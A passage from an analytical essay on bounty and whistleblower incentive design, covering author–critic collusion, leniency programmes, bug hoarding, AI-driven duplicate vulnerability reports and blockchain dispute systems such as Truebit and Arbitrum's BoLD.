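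An author can also pay a critic not to search for flaws. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model. It matters because a critic who doesn't search saves effort as well as collecting the author's money.

Suppose one plan in ten contains a flaw, and a search costs the critic $2 and always finds it. The penalty is $100, the bounty is $105 and there are no independent critics. An honest critic expects to earn $10.50 from a search, or $8.50 after costs, and the author expects to lose $10. If the author pays the critic $9 not to search, both are better off. The bounty would have to reach $120 to prevent this deal, but planting a flaw is profitable above $110, so no bounty prevents both. Setting the bounty equal to the penalty doesn't help either. If there is a 50% chance that an independent critic finds the flaw,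 any bounty between $70 and $220 prevents both.

### When reporting is part of the plan

Competition law offers the best evidence on what happens when rewards for reporting are too generous. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many authorities offer leniency, a reduced fine for a member that reports the cartel. *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) models two firms that decide in each period whether to collude and whether to report it. The firms collude without reporting if leniency is too low, but if it is too high, they repeatedly collude, turn themselves in and pay the reduced fines. The best rate makes silent cartels as hard to sustain as possible without making it attractive to collude and report.

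Chen and Rey give an example from a laboratory experiment by Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent. An unreported cartel had a 40% chance of detection, so its members would pay 40% of the fine on average. Under the generous version of the leniency programme, each player paid only 10% of the fine even if both reported. Chen and Rey say that more than 70% of the players colluded and reported in every period under this version, and that none did under a less generous one, set at the level they recommend based on their model.

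Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, tested terms that a cartel could not exploit. In groups of three, the first player to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid the full fine. Members of a cartel that charged the highest price could each expect about 2.8 points per period if they kept quiet and 0.5 if they all reported. Groups formed cartels 13% of the time under these terms, compared with 27% with fines but no leniency.

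These experiments suggest that people notice when they can profit by reporting their own scheme, and that the size of the reward makes a large difference. But the players were competing for modest sums, with no job to lose and perhaps few moral qualms about colluding in a game, so they had less to worry about than an engineer thinking about planting a security hole.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. FREE Policy Briefs, a series from a network of economics institutes, reports that the chemicals company Akzo received seven leniency reductions from the European Commission, three of them full immunity. Sumitomo took part in seven cartels and reported five of them itself. "Collude and report" would produce this pattern, but a company that belonged to many cartels and then decided to confess would have a similar record.

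Chen and Rey found that if a leniency programme were open to both firms, reporting together would become so attractive that the authority would do best to offer no leniency. A bounty programme has a similar reason to pay only the first critic who reports a flaw. If it paid for duplicates, the allied critic would collect R even when another critic reported the flaw first. The largest safe bounty would then be P + c, or $110 in the table's first three rows, however many independent critics were looking.

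### Why penalties for lying don't help

Whistleblower programmes have to discourage false reports, and they do so mainly by punishing people who lie. In Buccirossi and colleagues' basic model, an employee gets a reward if a court convicts the company and pays a sanction if it acquits. Suppose the court makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the company is guilty or innocent. The employee will then report a guilty company but not an innocent one as long as the reward is between one ninth of the sanction and nine times the sanction. With a $9,000 sanction, the reward can be anywhere from $1,000 to $81,000. A heavier sanction widens this range.

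The right reward can be hard to set. Givati (2016), in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, found that as the risk of false reports grows, the best reward rises over some range and falls over another. Still, false reports seem to be uncommon in practice. FREE Policy Briefs reports only a few anecdotal cases and says false reports have not been a major problem in the United States.

The sanction for lying does little to deter planted flaws, because a report of a planted flaw is true. In the example above, the court would uphold such a report nine times out of ten and would apply the sanction only when it made a mistake. The overseer therefore has to rely on the author's penalty and on whatever punishment the author and critic would face if someone proved that the flaw was deliberate.

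One advantage of an author's penalty is that it falls on a member of the pair. Polinsky and Shavell also studied officers who frame innocent people to collect a reward. The officer doesn't care how large the victim's fine is, so only the risk of punishment for framing deters the officer. If the authorities catch one framing in ten and fine the officer $10,000, any reward above about $1,100 makes framing worthwhile. Stopping bribery in the earlier example took a reward of $8,000, so no single reward prevents both bribery and framing. In their model, the best policy is to set the reward at one of the two limits, which prevents one kind of corruption and allows some of the other.

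An author and critic can avoid the penalty by making it fall on someone else. Suppose the author slips a flaw into a colleague's part of the hospital plan. The manager docks the colleague, the allied critic collects the bounty, and the pair lose nothing. They are in the same position as the officer who frames a stranger, so the last two rows of the table apply even though the manager thinks she is charging $100 per flaw. She can rely on the penalty only if she knows who wrote each step.

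### Authors who can't pay the penalty

An overseer can't charge an author more than the author has. Polinsky and Shavell limit every fine to the person's wealth. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that monetary sanctions may be too small when rewards are large, in which case criminal penalties are necessary.

Suppose a software company offers $1 million for a very serious security hole and can recover at most $50,000 from the engineer responsible. The engineer and an outside partner value the risk of prison and their other costs at $100,000. The largest safe bounty is $150,000 divided by 1 − q, where q is the chance that an independent critic reports the hole first. A $1 million bounty is therefore safe only if q is at least 85%, which seems optimistic for a flaw designed to be hard to find.

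The company could offer a smaller reward, but then honest researchers might not look for flaws, or might sell what they find to someone else. It could try to make detection and punishment more likely, which raises c. It could also require a deposit, as some blockchain systems do, and destroy part of it when someone proves a claim wrong, but few engineers would agree to deposit anywhere near $1 million.

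The true penalty can also be larger than the official one, which can make the bounty too low instead of too high. Say the manager docks $100 per flaw, but each confirmed flaw also costs the author $60 in future work, for a true penalty of $160. With no independent critics and a planting cost of $10, the safe range for the bounty is $160 to $170. A bounty of $105, which looks safe based on the official penalty, would lead the author to buy silence. For another author who is about to retire and doesn't care about future work, the safe range is still $100 to $110, so no single bounty suits both authors. If independent critics have a 50% chance of finding each flaw, the ranges become $80 to $340 and $50 to $220, and any bounty from $80 to $220 works for both.

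### Partners who can't sue each other

The model adds the author's and critic's gains together, as if they pooled their money. That is accurate for an author who reports flaws under a false name, but a separate critic could keep the whole bounty and leave the author to pay the penalty, and the author couldn't take the critic to court.

Polinsky and Shavell describe a related problem with bribes. If a restaurant owner pays an inspector to ignore a health violation, the inspector may come back and ask for more. An owner who expects this won't pay. The owner could also threaten to expose the inspector for taking the bribe unless the inspector returns some of it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the parties can often solve these problems by leaving no record of the payment or by having the inspector hand over the evidence.

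Handing over the evidence would work less well for a critic who has found a flaw in a plan, because the critic can't forget that step 140 wipes the pharmacy server and could prove it again by rereading the plan. A deal to keep quiet therefore has to last as long as the flaw does. A deal to plant a flaw can be over in a day, and the author can reduce the risk by asking for a share of the money before revealing where the flaw is. Mistrust between author and critic is therefore probably better at preventing deals to keep quiet than deals to plant flaws.

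It protects less against people who expect to work together again. Polinsky and Shavell note that an officer may honour a corrupt bargain to attract more bribes later. Buccirossi and colleagues describe a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu in which rewards for reporting strongly deterred one-off deals but had a smaller effect on repeated relationships. Two engineers who regularly review each other's code might not need to exchange money, because each could repay the other by planting flaws for them to find.

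Limiting how often a critic can collect bounties on the same author's work might break up such partnerships, but it could also make critics easier to bribe. Chen and Rey found that denying leniency to repeat offenders could make the whole leniency programme useless, because a cartel could report itself once and then collude safely, knowing that no member would gain from reporting again. Likewise, a critic who has reached the limit for one author gains nothing by reporting that author's next mistake, so the author can buy the critic's silence very cheaply. Assigning a different critic would avoid this problem.

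### What penalties do to honest authors

Most flaws are honest mistakes, and a penalty large enough to discourage planting applies to those too. If the penalty is $100 per flaw, an author who expects to make three mistakes in a 200-step plan expects to lose $300. The manager can add $300 to the author's fee, which keeps average pay the same while each extra flaw still costs the author $100. But the number of mistakes varies, and an author who can't afford a bad month may refuse difficult jobs or copy an old plan that doesn't quite fit. In their review of earlier theory, Buccirossi and colleagues mention similar worries about whistleblower rewards, including that the rewards could weaken firms' incentives to innovate and cooperate.

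A financial penalty for each flaw found also gives authors a reason to leave out notes and explanations that would help critics find flaws. Leaving these out lowers q, which raises the smallest safe bounty and reduces the largest, so a higher penalty may undo part of its own benefit.

Authors sometimes notice their own mistakes after handing in the work. If the manager charges the author P = $100 no matter who reports a flaw, an author who confesses loses $100, while one who keeps quiet and has a 50% chance of being caught loses $50 on average. The manager could fix this by charging less than $50 for flaws that authors report themselves. Planting flaws to confess to them would still lose money, because the author would pay the reduced charge and nobody would receive a bounty. The discount would have to end before the critics start work. Otherwise, authors could wait until a critic was about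 to report a flaw and confess first.

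## When does a critic gain by holding findings back?

A critic can withhold a flaw without the author's help, so raising the author's penalty does nothing to prevent it. The critic's decision depends on how fast the bounty is rising and how likely someone else is to report the flaw first.

### A reward that rises until someone claims it

In Stuart Schechter's proposed market for security flaws, the reward for the first report of a new flaw rises until someone claims it, then resets. A tester who found a flaw would have to weigh the larger reward from waiting against the risk that someone else reports first. A minor flaw earns only a fraction of the current reward, perhaps a tenth. A trusted third party checks the reports and makes the payments, so the company can't read a report and then refuse to pay for it.

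The company doesn't need to know in advance what price testers will accept. Competition makes them sell easy flaws cheaply, and the reward for a hard flaw rises until someone thinks finding it is worth the work. But as Ozment noted, the company saves money by getting reports more slowly. A tester who has already found a flaw can report it now or hold it for a higher reward.

### The waiting rule

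Let R be the current reward, r the amount it rises each day, and h the chance each day that a rival reports the same flaw. A critic who waits one more day risks losing R, with probability h, to gain r. When h is small, waiting pays as long as r is greater than hR, so the critic should report once the reward reaches

R = r/h.

Suppose the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 a day, and a critic finds a flaw on the first day. If h is 0.5%, the critic does best by waiting 100 days, until the reward is $200. If h is 1%, the critic should report at once.

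| Daily chance that a rival reports the flaw | Reward to wait for | Days to wait | Chance of losing the reward | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $400 | 300 | 53% | $189 |
| 0.5% | $200 | 100 | 39% | $121 |
| 0.75% | $133 | 33 | 22% | $104 |
| 1% | $100 | 0 | 0% | $100 |

A critic waits as long as the reward grows by a larger percentage each day than the chance of losing it. A $1 rise is 1% of $100 but only 0.5% of $200, so a fixed daily rise gives less reason to wait as the reward grows. A company that wants a rising reward without hoarding can keep the rise small. If h, the daily chance of losing the reward, is 0.5% and the reward starts at $100, a rise of up to 50 cents a day gives nobody a reason to wait. A reward that grew by 1% of its current value every day would be much worse, because a critic with the same h would hold the flaw until the company stopped raising the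 reward.

A small gain for the critic can be expensive for the company. In the 0.5% row, the critic makes an average of $21 by waiting, but the flaw goes unreported for an average of 79 days, and the company pays whoever reports it about $179 instead of $100.

The rule assumes that critics care only about their average payout, but many people would rather have a certain $100 than a 61% chance of $200. It also assumes that the critic can estimate h, that h stays the same, and that rivals report flaws as soon as they find them. If all the critics are waiting for the reward to reach $200, none of them risks losing it to a rival at $150, but each would want to report at $199, just before the others.

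Resets also shorten the wait. Suppose that on 1% of days somebody reports a different flaw, which sends the reward back to $100. The critic still has the unreported flaw, which is then worth about $110 on average, but has to start waiting again. With h at 0.5%, the critic should now report the flaw when the reward reaches about $140 instead of $200. At $140, waiting one more day loses the critic an average of 70 cents through the risk that a rival reports the same flaw and 30 cents through the risk of a reset, which together equal the $1 rise in the reward.

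Ozment cited laboratory experiments on goods sold one after another, in which bidders sometimes didn't know how many more sales there would be. Applied to flaws, the results suggest that testers accept lower prices on average when they are unsure whether they will get another chance to sell, which would save the company money. However, the experiments involved ordinary auctions, in which nobody was searching for anything.

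### Fixed rewards with a date attached

If the reward never changes, r is zero and a critic can only lose money by waiting. The critic then needs some other reason to hold a flaw back, and companies have sometimes given critics one.

Google used to run a contest called Pwnium, where researchers could present attacks on its Chrome software for large prizes on one day a year at a security conference. In *Pwnium V*, Willis (2015) announced that Google was replacing the contest with year-round rewards of up to $50,000. One of his reasons was "removing the incentive for bug hoarding". He wrote that a researcher who found a contest-quality set of bugs would very probably wait for the contest, which left users at risk and meant that somebody else might find the same bugs first.

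If a researcher finds a flaw eleven months before a contest, and there is a 0.5% chance each day that someone else finds it, the researcher has about a 19% chance of still being the only one who knows about it when the contest starts. Waiting therefore pays only if the prize is more than about five times what the flaw would earn immediately. Contest prizes can easily be that large, especially if the regular programme doesn't cover that kind of flaw. Willis didn't say how many bugs researchers had held back, so the announcement is better evidence that Google was worried about the practice than of how common it was. But Google had dealt with the contestants for years, and it gave up a well-known event partly because of this concern.

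A price rise that critics expect has the same effect. When the hospital manager promises to raise her bounty from $100 to $250, a critic who faces a 1% daily chance of losing the flaw will hold it for up to 91 days. The manager could prevent this by promising to pay the difference afterwards to anyone who reports in the three months before the rise, since they would then gain nothing by waiting.

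Limits on payment can also delay reports. If the manager pays each critic for at most three flaws a month, a critic who finds five in March will save two for April. A limit on the size of a rising reward has the opposite effect, because nobody has a reason to wait once the reward stops growing. Ozment pointed out that such a limit also discourages testers from taking part.

### Splitting one flaw into several

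Schechter's market resets the reward after every report, however minor, because flaws can be related. This makes it less profitable to split one mistake into several reports. Suppose the reward has reached $150 and a critic can describe one mistake as four separate flaws. Without a reset, the critic would earn $600. With a reset to $100, the critic earns $150 for the first report and $100 for each of the others, or $450, which is still three times what the critic would earn by reporting the mistake honestly.

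Charging for each report would reduce the profit further, and Ozment mentioned a charge to cover the cost of handling reports. If the charge equalled the starting reward, the three extra reports would earn nothing, but an honest report of a new flaw on the day after a reset would also earn nothing.

The reset also encourages critics to spread out their reports of findings that really are separate. A critic who has found three unrelated flaws earns $350 by reporting them all at once when the reward is $150. The critic can earn $450 by reporting one and then waiting 50 days before reporting each of the others, if nobody else finds them first.

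A more direct defence is to pay for each underlying problem, however many reports describe it. Google's reviewers already sort findings in roughly this way, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025). One report can lead to several bugs, which the reviewers send to different product teams, but they treat bugs with the same underlying problem as duplicates. If payment followed that count, a critic would earn nothing extra by splitting one problem across several reports.

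Someone still has to decide what counts as one problem. In the hospital plan, one clock with the wrong time zone caused errors in four steps, and correcting the clock would fix them all. If the author had instead misunderstood the time zones and typed a wrong time into each step, that one misunderstanding would have left four errors to correct separately. Counting the corrections is probably the fairest method, since a critic who found only one of the four would have left three in the plan. But the manager saves money whenever she merges two findings, so critics may reasonably want someone else to decide.

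### What bounty records can show

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after barely changing its rates since 2013. Wang and colleagues used the change to study how security researchers respond to higher rewards. They compared 957 separate security flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024 with 367 flaws from two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

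After the change, the main programme received about 50 flaws a month, up from roughly 37. Overall, doubling the average payment would bring in only about 20% more flaws. The response was much stronger in the most sensitive products, where reports rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. Reports to the other two programmes did not change significantly. When Wang and colleagues left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme that October, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in the most valuable flaws remained.

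Researchers could have been holding back some of these valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues warned that flaws can take weeks or months to find, so extra effort should show up gradually. Yet they estimated an immediate jump of about two flaws a month in the top category at the time of the change. Researchers who already had flaws to sell would produce such a jump, but so would a few skilled newcomers who started in July, and new researchers did report many of the additional flaws.

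The study can't distinguish these explanations because it dates each flaw by when the researcher reported it, not when they found it. If researchers hoarded flaws before an expected rise in rewards, they should have reported fewer in that period, but there were only about six top-category flaws in the previous eighteen months, too few for a dip to be noticeable. The programme's history is a reason to doubt that hoarding explains much of the increase. After eleven years of nearly constant rewards, few researchers would have held back a valuable flaw in the hope of a rise unless they knew Google was planning one.

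*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) suggests when hoarding would be most tempting. It examined payments from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of opening, and the rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme pays for a quarter as many flaws in its 32nd week as in its first. Later flaws earned more on average, but not enough to keep researchers interested, and many moved on to newer programmes.

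If h for a particular flaw fell at the same rate, from 1% a day to 0.25%, the critic in the table would go from reporting at once to waiting 300 days. That probably overstates the fall in h, because discoveries slow down partly as the easy flaws run out, which is only weak evidence about a rival's chance of finding a particular remaining flaw. But discoveries also slow down because researchers leave, which does lower h. Maillart and colleagues also argued that each researcher brings different skills and finds only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. If so, h may often be low even when a programme has many participants.

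Maillart and colleagues recommended concentrating researchers' attention after a major software update, for example by temporarily raising rewards. This might work well the first time, but if a company does it with every update, researchers will learn to save their findings for the next update, as Willis thought they did for Pwnium.

### Agreements to wait

Critics can also lower h by agreement. Ozment warned that testers might agree not to report anything until the reward reached some minimum. If everyone who could find a flaw joins the agreement, h is zero and, under the rule, they should wait for as long as the reward keeps rising.

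Agreements to delay reporting are fragile. Suppose two testers know about the same flaw and agree to wait until the reward rises to $400, then report it and take $200 each. Once the reward passes $200, either tester would do better by reporting alone. Each can see this, so each has a reason to report slightly before the other, and the agreement may collapse long before the reward reaches $200.

Ozment's main defence was to keep the number of testers secret and let them stay anonymous. Testers who collude then can't be sure that their group includes everyone, and if somebody reports early, they can't tell whether it was one of them. He also warned the company against offering things that would help testers organise, such as an official discussion group.

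One of his other suggestions works against this. To attract testers, he wanted the company to credit the finder of each flaw publicly, under a pseudonym if the finder preferred. A group that knew its members' pseudonyms could then see who had broken the agreement. A member could avoid being identified by reporting under a new name, but would give up the credit.

### Hoarders who can't lose the reward

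Critics report findings because they fear losing the bounty, and some payment systems accidentally remove that fear. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) found this problem in bounties for smart contracts, small programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together).

The Hydra system runs several independently written versions of the same smart contract side by side. If the versions disagree, the contract stops and pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement. An attacker who finds a flaw in one version can claim that bounty, or keep quiet and look for a flaw that fools every version in the same way, which would let them steal all the money in the contract. But an honest researcher may claim the bounty first, which stops the contract and leaves the attacker with nothing.

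Let g be the number of times rarer it is for a flaw to fool every version than to affect at least one. If the attacker searches as fast as all the honest researchers combined, reporting is more profitable when

bounty > contract balance/(g + 1).

Breidenbach and colleagues estimated that g averaged 4,400 for sets of three programs from an earlier NASA experiment. At that value, a bounty of about $230 would protect a contract holding $1 million. The required bounty depends heavily on how independent the programs are. If g were only 100, it would be about $9,900.

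The calculation fails if the attacker can see an honest claim before it takes effect. New transactions on a blockchain such as Ethereum are visible before they are processed, and a user can pay a higher fee to have one processed sooner. An attacker who has found a flaw can therefore keep it secret, watch for a rival's claim and get their own processed first. Breidenbach and colleagues called this bug withholding. The attacker collects the bounty if a rival submits a claim and the whole balance if none does in time, so the attacker loses nothing by withholding. In the waiting rule, h is effectively zero because rivals may still find the flaw but can't take the reward.

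Even if a claim's contents are sealed, an attacker who sees it appear knows to hurry. Breidenbach and colleagues proposed hiding the claim's existence as well. The researcher sends a deposit to what looks like an ordinary new address, and later reveals a key proving that the address contained a claim. The attacker can't tell when a rival has filed a claim, so they would have to keep filing claims just in case, each with a new deposit. With a $100,000 bounty, a week of competition and about 25 minutes to reveal each claim, a deposit of $278 was enough to make that strategy unprofitable.

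The same weakness could exist wherever a critic gets early warning of rival reports. The HackerOne employee who resold other people's findings could read them as they arrived. Someone in that position could have held back flaws they had found quite safely, reporting each one only when a rival's report came in.

### What AI does to the competition

In 2004 Ozment left open the question of how often testers find the same flaws. He wrote that if flaws were scattered at random, a tester who had found one would not need to fear that someone else would find it too. But testers who searched in similar ways might still find the same flaws.

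AI tools now lead many people to search for flaws in similar ways, and so to find the same ones. The best evidence comes from the private mailing list for reporting security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said the list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said that most of the new reports were correct, and that the list now received duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. Another maintainer, greg k-h (2026), saw separate groups report the same problem within the few days it took to merge a fix.

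*Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel's documentation, now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as already public. It says several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication" from people running the same tools.

Critics have little reason to hoard flaws like these. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody else will report a flaw within a week. A $100 reward would have to rise by roughly $10 a day to make waiting worthwhile, and a critic promised double the reward next week would only just break even by waiting.

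The kernel is an unusual case because its code is open and many people want to find flaws in it. Duplicate reports are also a biased sample, because they only cover flaws that at least two people found and reported. They can't show how many flaws only one person knows about. Sprague (2026) argued in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who use the same models share the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which makes its money from human bug hunters, but the argument is plausible and fits with the duplicates, since tools that find the same flaws probably miss many of the same ones too.

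AI may therefore be dividing flaws into two groups, with h very high for those that common tools find and low for the rest. A critic can check which kind they have by running the popular models on the same code. If the models keep missing the flaw, the critic can wait with more confidence. The expected release of a new public model would act as a deadline, since that model might find the flaw on its first day.

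*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a bounty programme that pays only the first finder, and concludes that policies to reduce duplicate reports can leave the company worse off. Its hackers choose how hard to search but not when to report, so the model doesn't cover hoarding. But hoarding may be a further reason not to punish duplicates. If a company flooded with duplicates charges for each one, researchers may avoid the places where others are looking, and anyone holding back a flaw there would then run less risk of someone else reporting it first.

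An overseer can also run the common tools before inviting any critics. This is cheap and avoids paying bounties for flaws that anyone could have found. The remaining flaws would then mostly be ones the tools miss, which are the flaws a critic risks least by holding back. The overseer therefore has even more reason to keep the bounty constant and not to announce increases in advance.

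## How do blockchain dispute systems stop people from challenging their own errors?

Some blockchain systems pay anyone who can show that a posted result is wrong, and people can take part without giving their real names. One person can therefore post a false result under one name and collect the reward for exposing it under another. The systems' designers anticipated this and published detailed defences, including deposits that cheaters forfeit and rewards that shrink when several people claim them.

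### Why pay strangers to check?

Each computer that maintains a blockchain such as Ethereum repeats every calculation, so an error by one of them doesn't spread far. This is safe but slow. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) compares Ethereum's capacity for processing and checking transactions to a typical smartphone's.

For a larger calculation, one person can do the work on their own computer and post only the answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it before a deadline. Checking the answer can take as long as the original calculation. No company employs the critics, and few people will spend hours checking a stranger's arithmetic unpaid, so the system offers a reward.

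Settling a dispute takes much less computation than checking the whole calculation. Suppose an author and a critic disagree about a calculation with a billion steps. They compare their results at the halfway point. If the results match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. After about 30 rounds of halving, only one disputed step is left, and Ethereum's computers run that step to see who is right.

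Blockchain dispute systems require authors and critics to put down deposits in advance, which they lose if they turn out to be wrong. An author who challenges their own error from a second account therefore still loses the author's deposit. A rule against challenging your own work would be useless, because anyone can open as many accounts as they like.

### Truebit's deliberate errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system of this kind. A customer offers a fee for a calculation, a lottery picks an author, and the author posts an answer. Any critic who has put down a deposit can then challenge it.

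Authors who stand to lose a deposit will rarely post wrong answers, so with an ordinary bounty, critics would rarely find any and would stop looking. Authors could then cheat safely. Truebit therefore makes the author post a wrong answer in about one task in a thousand, and a critic who catches one of these *forced errors* wins a jackpot. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 for a critic to break even. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated at 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation itself.

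Truebit uses forced errors, which are flaws that the author plants on the overseer's orders. The author first commits to two sealed answers, one right and one wrong. A random number then determines which one the author posts. The number combines a secret that the author fixed beforehand with data from the next block of Ethereum transactions, so neither the author nor the customer can predict it. Critics learn the secret only after they have decided whether to challenge. If someone challenges a forced error, the author must reveal the right answer, so the customer still gets it.

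### The 990 ETH problem

The jackpot is a tempting target for an author with a second account. Teutsch and Reitwießner gave the example of a deposit of 10 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and an expected jackpot of 1,000 ETH per task. Someone who posted a false answer and then challenged it would, on average, gain

1,000 − 10 = 990 ETH

without doing any useful work. Other critics would also have less reason to take part.

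The 1,000 ETH in this example is an average over all tasks. Truebit pays the jackpot only for forced errors, so if one task in a thousand has a forced error, the prize would have to be about a million ETH to reach that average. If the prize were 1,000 ETH, a cheat who always gave false answers would win it about once in a thousand attempts and lose 10 ETH on nearly all the others, an average loss of about 9 ETH per attempt.

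Truebit's main defence is to require deposits larger than the average jackpot per task plus the cost of settling a dispute. A rich group could volunteer for every task, post nonsense and wait for a forced error, but it would lose more in deposits than it won.

This works only if forced errors are unpredictable. An author who could spot them in advance would volunteer only for those tasks. Clément Lesaege pointed out that an author could also influence the random number by paying the people who add blocks to Ethereum to throw away any block that didn't produce a forced error. The author would have to share the secret with them to do this, so Truebit punishes leaks. If a secret gets out, the system discards the author's answers and picks another author for the task in a new lottery. Half of the first author's deposit goes to whoever reported the leak, and the system destroys the other half.

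Truebit imposes harsher penalties for errors it didn't order. Critics who expose one share at most half of the author's deposit, and the author can't recover the rest, even as one of those critics. With a 10 ETH deposit, an author who plants an error and reports it loses at least 5 ETH.

Holding back half the deposit makes buying a critic's silence more attractive. If a critic finds an honest mistake, reporting it costs the author 10 ETH and earns the critic 5 ETH, so together they save 5 ETH by keeping quiet. By the lower limit worked out earlier, the bounty is large enough only if an independent critic has at least a 50% chance of reporting the mistake. But the author doesn't know which anonymous critics are checking the answer, and a critic who takes the author's money can still challenge from another account.

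### What extra identities earn

A cheat could also use several accounts to claim more than one share of a jackpot. If Truebit divided the prize equally, someone who made two of three challenges would take two thirds of it. Truebit therefore reduces the payment as the number of challengers rises.

The paper gives two versions of this rule. In the protocol description, each challenger receives J/2^(k−1), where J is the full jackpot for the task. In the later analysis of collusion, that amount is the most Truebit can pay all the challengers combined. The table shows what one person would earn by making every challenge.

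| Accounts used | J/2^(k−1) to each account | J/2^(k−1) in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | J |
| 2 | J | J/2 |
| 3 | 3J/4 | J/4 |

If each account receives the full amount given by the expression, a cheat neither gains nor loses money by adding a second account, but does reduce what any rival receives. The cheat starts losing money only with a third account. If the expression caps the total payout, every extra account loses the cheat money, including the second.

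The paper's argument supports the version that limits the total. A second account can at most double a person's share of the prize, so halving the prize whenever someone adds a challenge cancels the gain. For example, a person with one challenge out of 99 gets about 1.01% of the prize. With a second challenge, they would get 2% of a prize half as large, which is 1% of the original.

The rule also reduces the pay of honest critics. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect authors to challenge their own forced errors and allow it. The author gets no fee for a task with a forced error, and the chance of winning the jackpot gives the author a reason to keep the error secret. But if the author always challenges, an independent critic who finds the error gets half of J/2, or a quarter of the jackpot. When checking costs $1, the jackpot therefore has to be about $4,000 instead of $1,000.

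An attacker could also use the rule to drive critics away by challenging one forced error a hundred times, which would reduce everybody's payment to almost nothing. Critics might then give up, and the attacker could post a false answer that nobody checked. Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence is for critics to choose tasks at random. If there are five honest critics per task on average, the chance that they all miss a particular false answer is less than 1%. This assumes critics keep working after losing jackpots they had earned.

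### Steadier pay for authors and critics

Even without an attacker, a critic's income from Truebit would be erratic. If one task in a thousand contained a forced error, about 37% of critics who checked a thousand tasks would never see one. In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) gave this unpredictability as their reason for changing the design.

Their version picks at least two authors at random for each task and pays each a fee if their answers agree. If the answers differ, the authors go through the dispute process and the losers forfeit their deposits. There are no forced errors or jackpots. An attacker who controls a sixth of the accounts has at most a 2.8% chance of being picked for both places, or less than 0.5% for all three if the customer pays for a third author.

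Authors might still save work by copying from each other. To discourage this, each author must submit a record of the calculation's intermediate steps combined with a personal secret. Koch and Reitwießner argued that a copier would in practice have to give that secret to whoever did the work, and that person could use it to claim half the copier's deposit.

Outsiders can challenge the answer too. If only one succeeds, they receive half of the forfeited deposits. If several succeed, they receive less. The system destroys the rest, so a person who secretly controls all the chosen authors can't get more than half the money back by exposing them.

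Koch and Reitwießner also expected the outside reward to break up conspiracies. Suppose three authors, with deposits of 10 ETH each, agree to post the same false answer. If one of them challenges it from a secret account and all three lose their deposits, the traitor receives 15 ETH and comes out 5 ETH ahead. But with two authors, the minimum, the traitor receives 10 ETH and loses 10 ETH, which is unlikely to tempt someone who expects to profit from the false answer.

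It isn't clear which version is better. Koch and Reitwießner acknowledged that groups that share answers might be more dangerous in their version, since outsiders have less reason to check, and thought only experience could settle the matter.

### When the delay is the prize

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum and posts the results there, where anyone has about a week to dispute them. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that now handles these disputes.

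A false result is unlikely to survive a dispute, but it can still delay everyone who is waiting to withdraw money. Offchain Labs' *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* explains that the attacker in such cases aims only to stop the network from confirming results, not to get a wrong one accepted. In October 2024, Arbitrum estimated that an extra week's delay would cost its users about $3.27 million, assuming the $3.4 billion on the network could have earned 5% a year elsewhere.

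To post a result, an author has to deposit 3,600 ETH, worth about $9.2 million at the time. It would seem natural to give a cheat's deposit to whoever proves the result wrong. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, citing Ed Felten, one of BoLD's designers, explains why that is risky: an adversary "can sometimes profit by placing the honest bonds themselves". (Arbitrum calls the deposits bonds.)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has bet on a fall in the price of Arbitrum's own currency, and that a week's delay is worth $1 million to them. The attacker posts a false result under one name and puts up the money to defend the true one under another. The true result wins. If the winner receives the whole $9.2 million, the attacker loses only fees and the use of the money for a few weeks, and makes nearly $1 million on the bet. An honest defender might put up the deposit first and take the reward, but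 the attacker knows when the false result is coming and can have the second deposit ready.

In the earlier model, a bounty equal to the author's penalty was safe because it left the author and critic no richer. The model left out anything the author might gain from the flaw itself. If that gain is V, and no independent critic gets in first, the pair's joint gain is

R − P − c + V.

When R equals P, this is V − c, so the pair gains from the attack whenever the disruption is worth more to them than the effort of arranging it. To deter the attack, the overseer must keep the pair from recovering the full penalty.

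### Sending the money to a treasury

BoLD sends confiscated deposits to a treasury that Arbitrum's community controls by vote. Defenders get their own deposits back, and 1% of the confiscated money goes to those who put up deposits during the dispute. Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, also requires these defenders to pass an identity check and the community to vote to pay them, so an attacker can't collect anonymously as a defender.

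The attacker has little to collect in any case. A full dispute requires deposits of 555 and 79 ETH besides the 3,600 ETH, so an attacker who loses one of each forfeits 4,234 ETH. Even if the 1% applied to the full amount, an attacker playing both sides would recover only 42 ETH.

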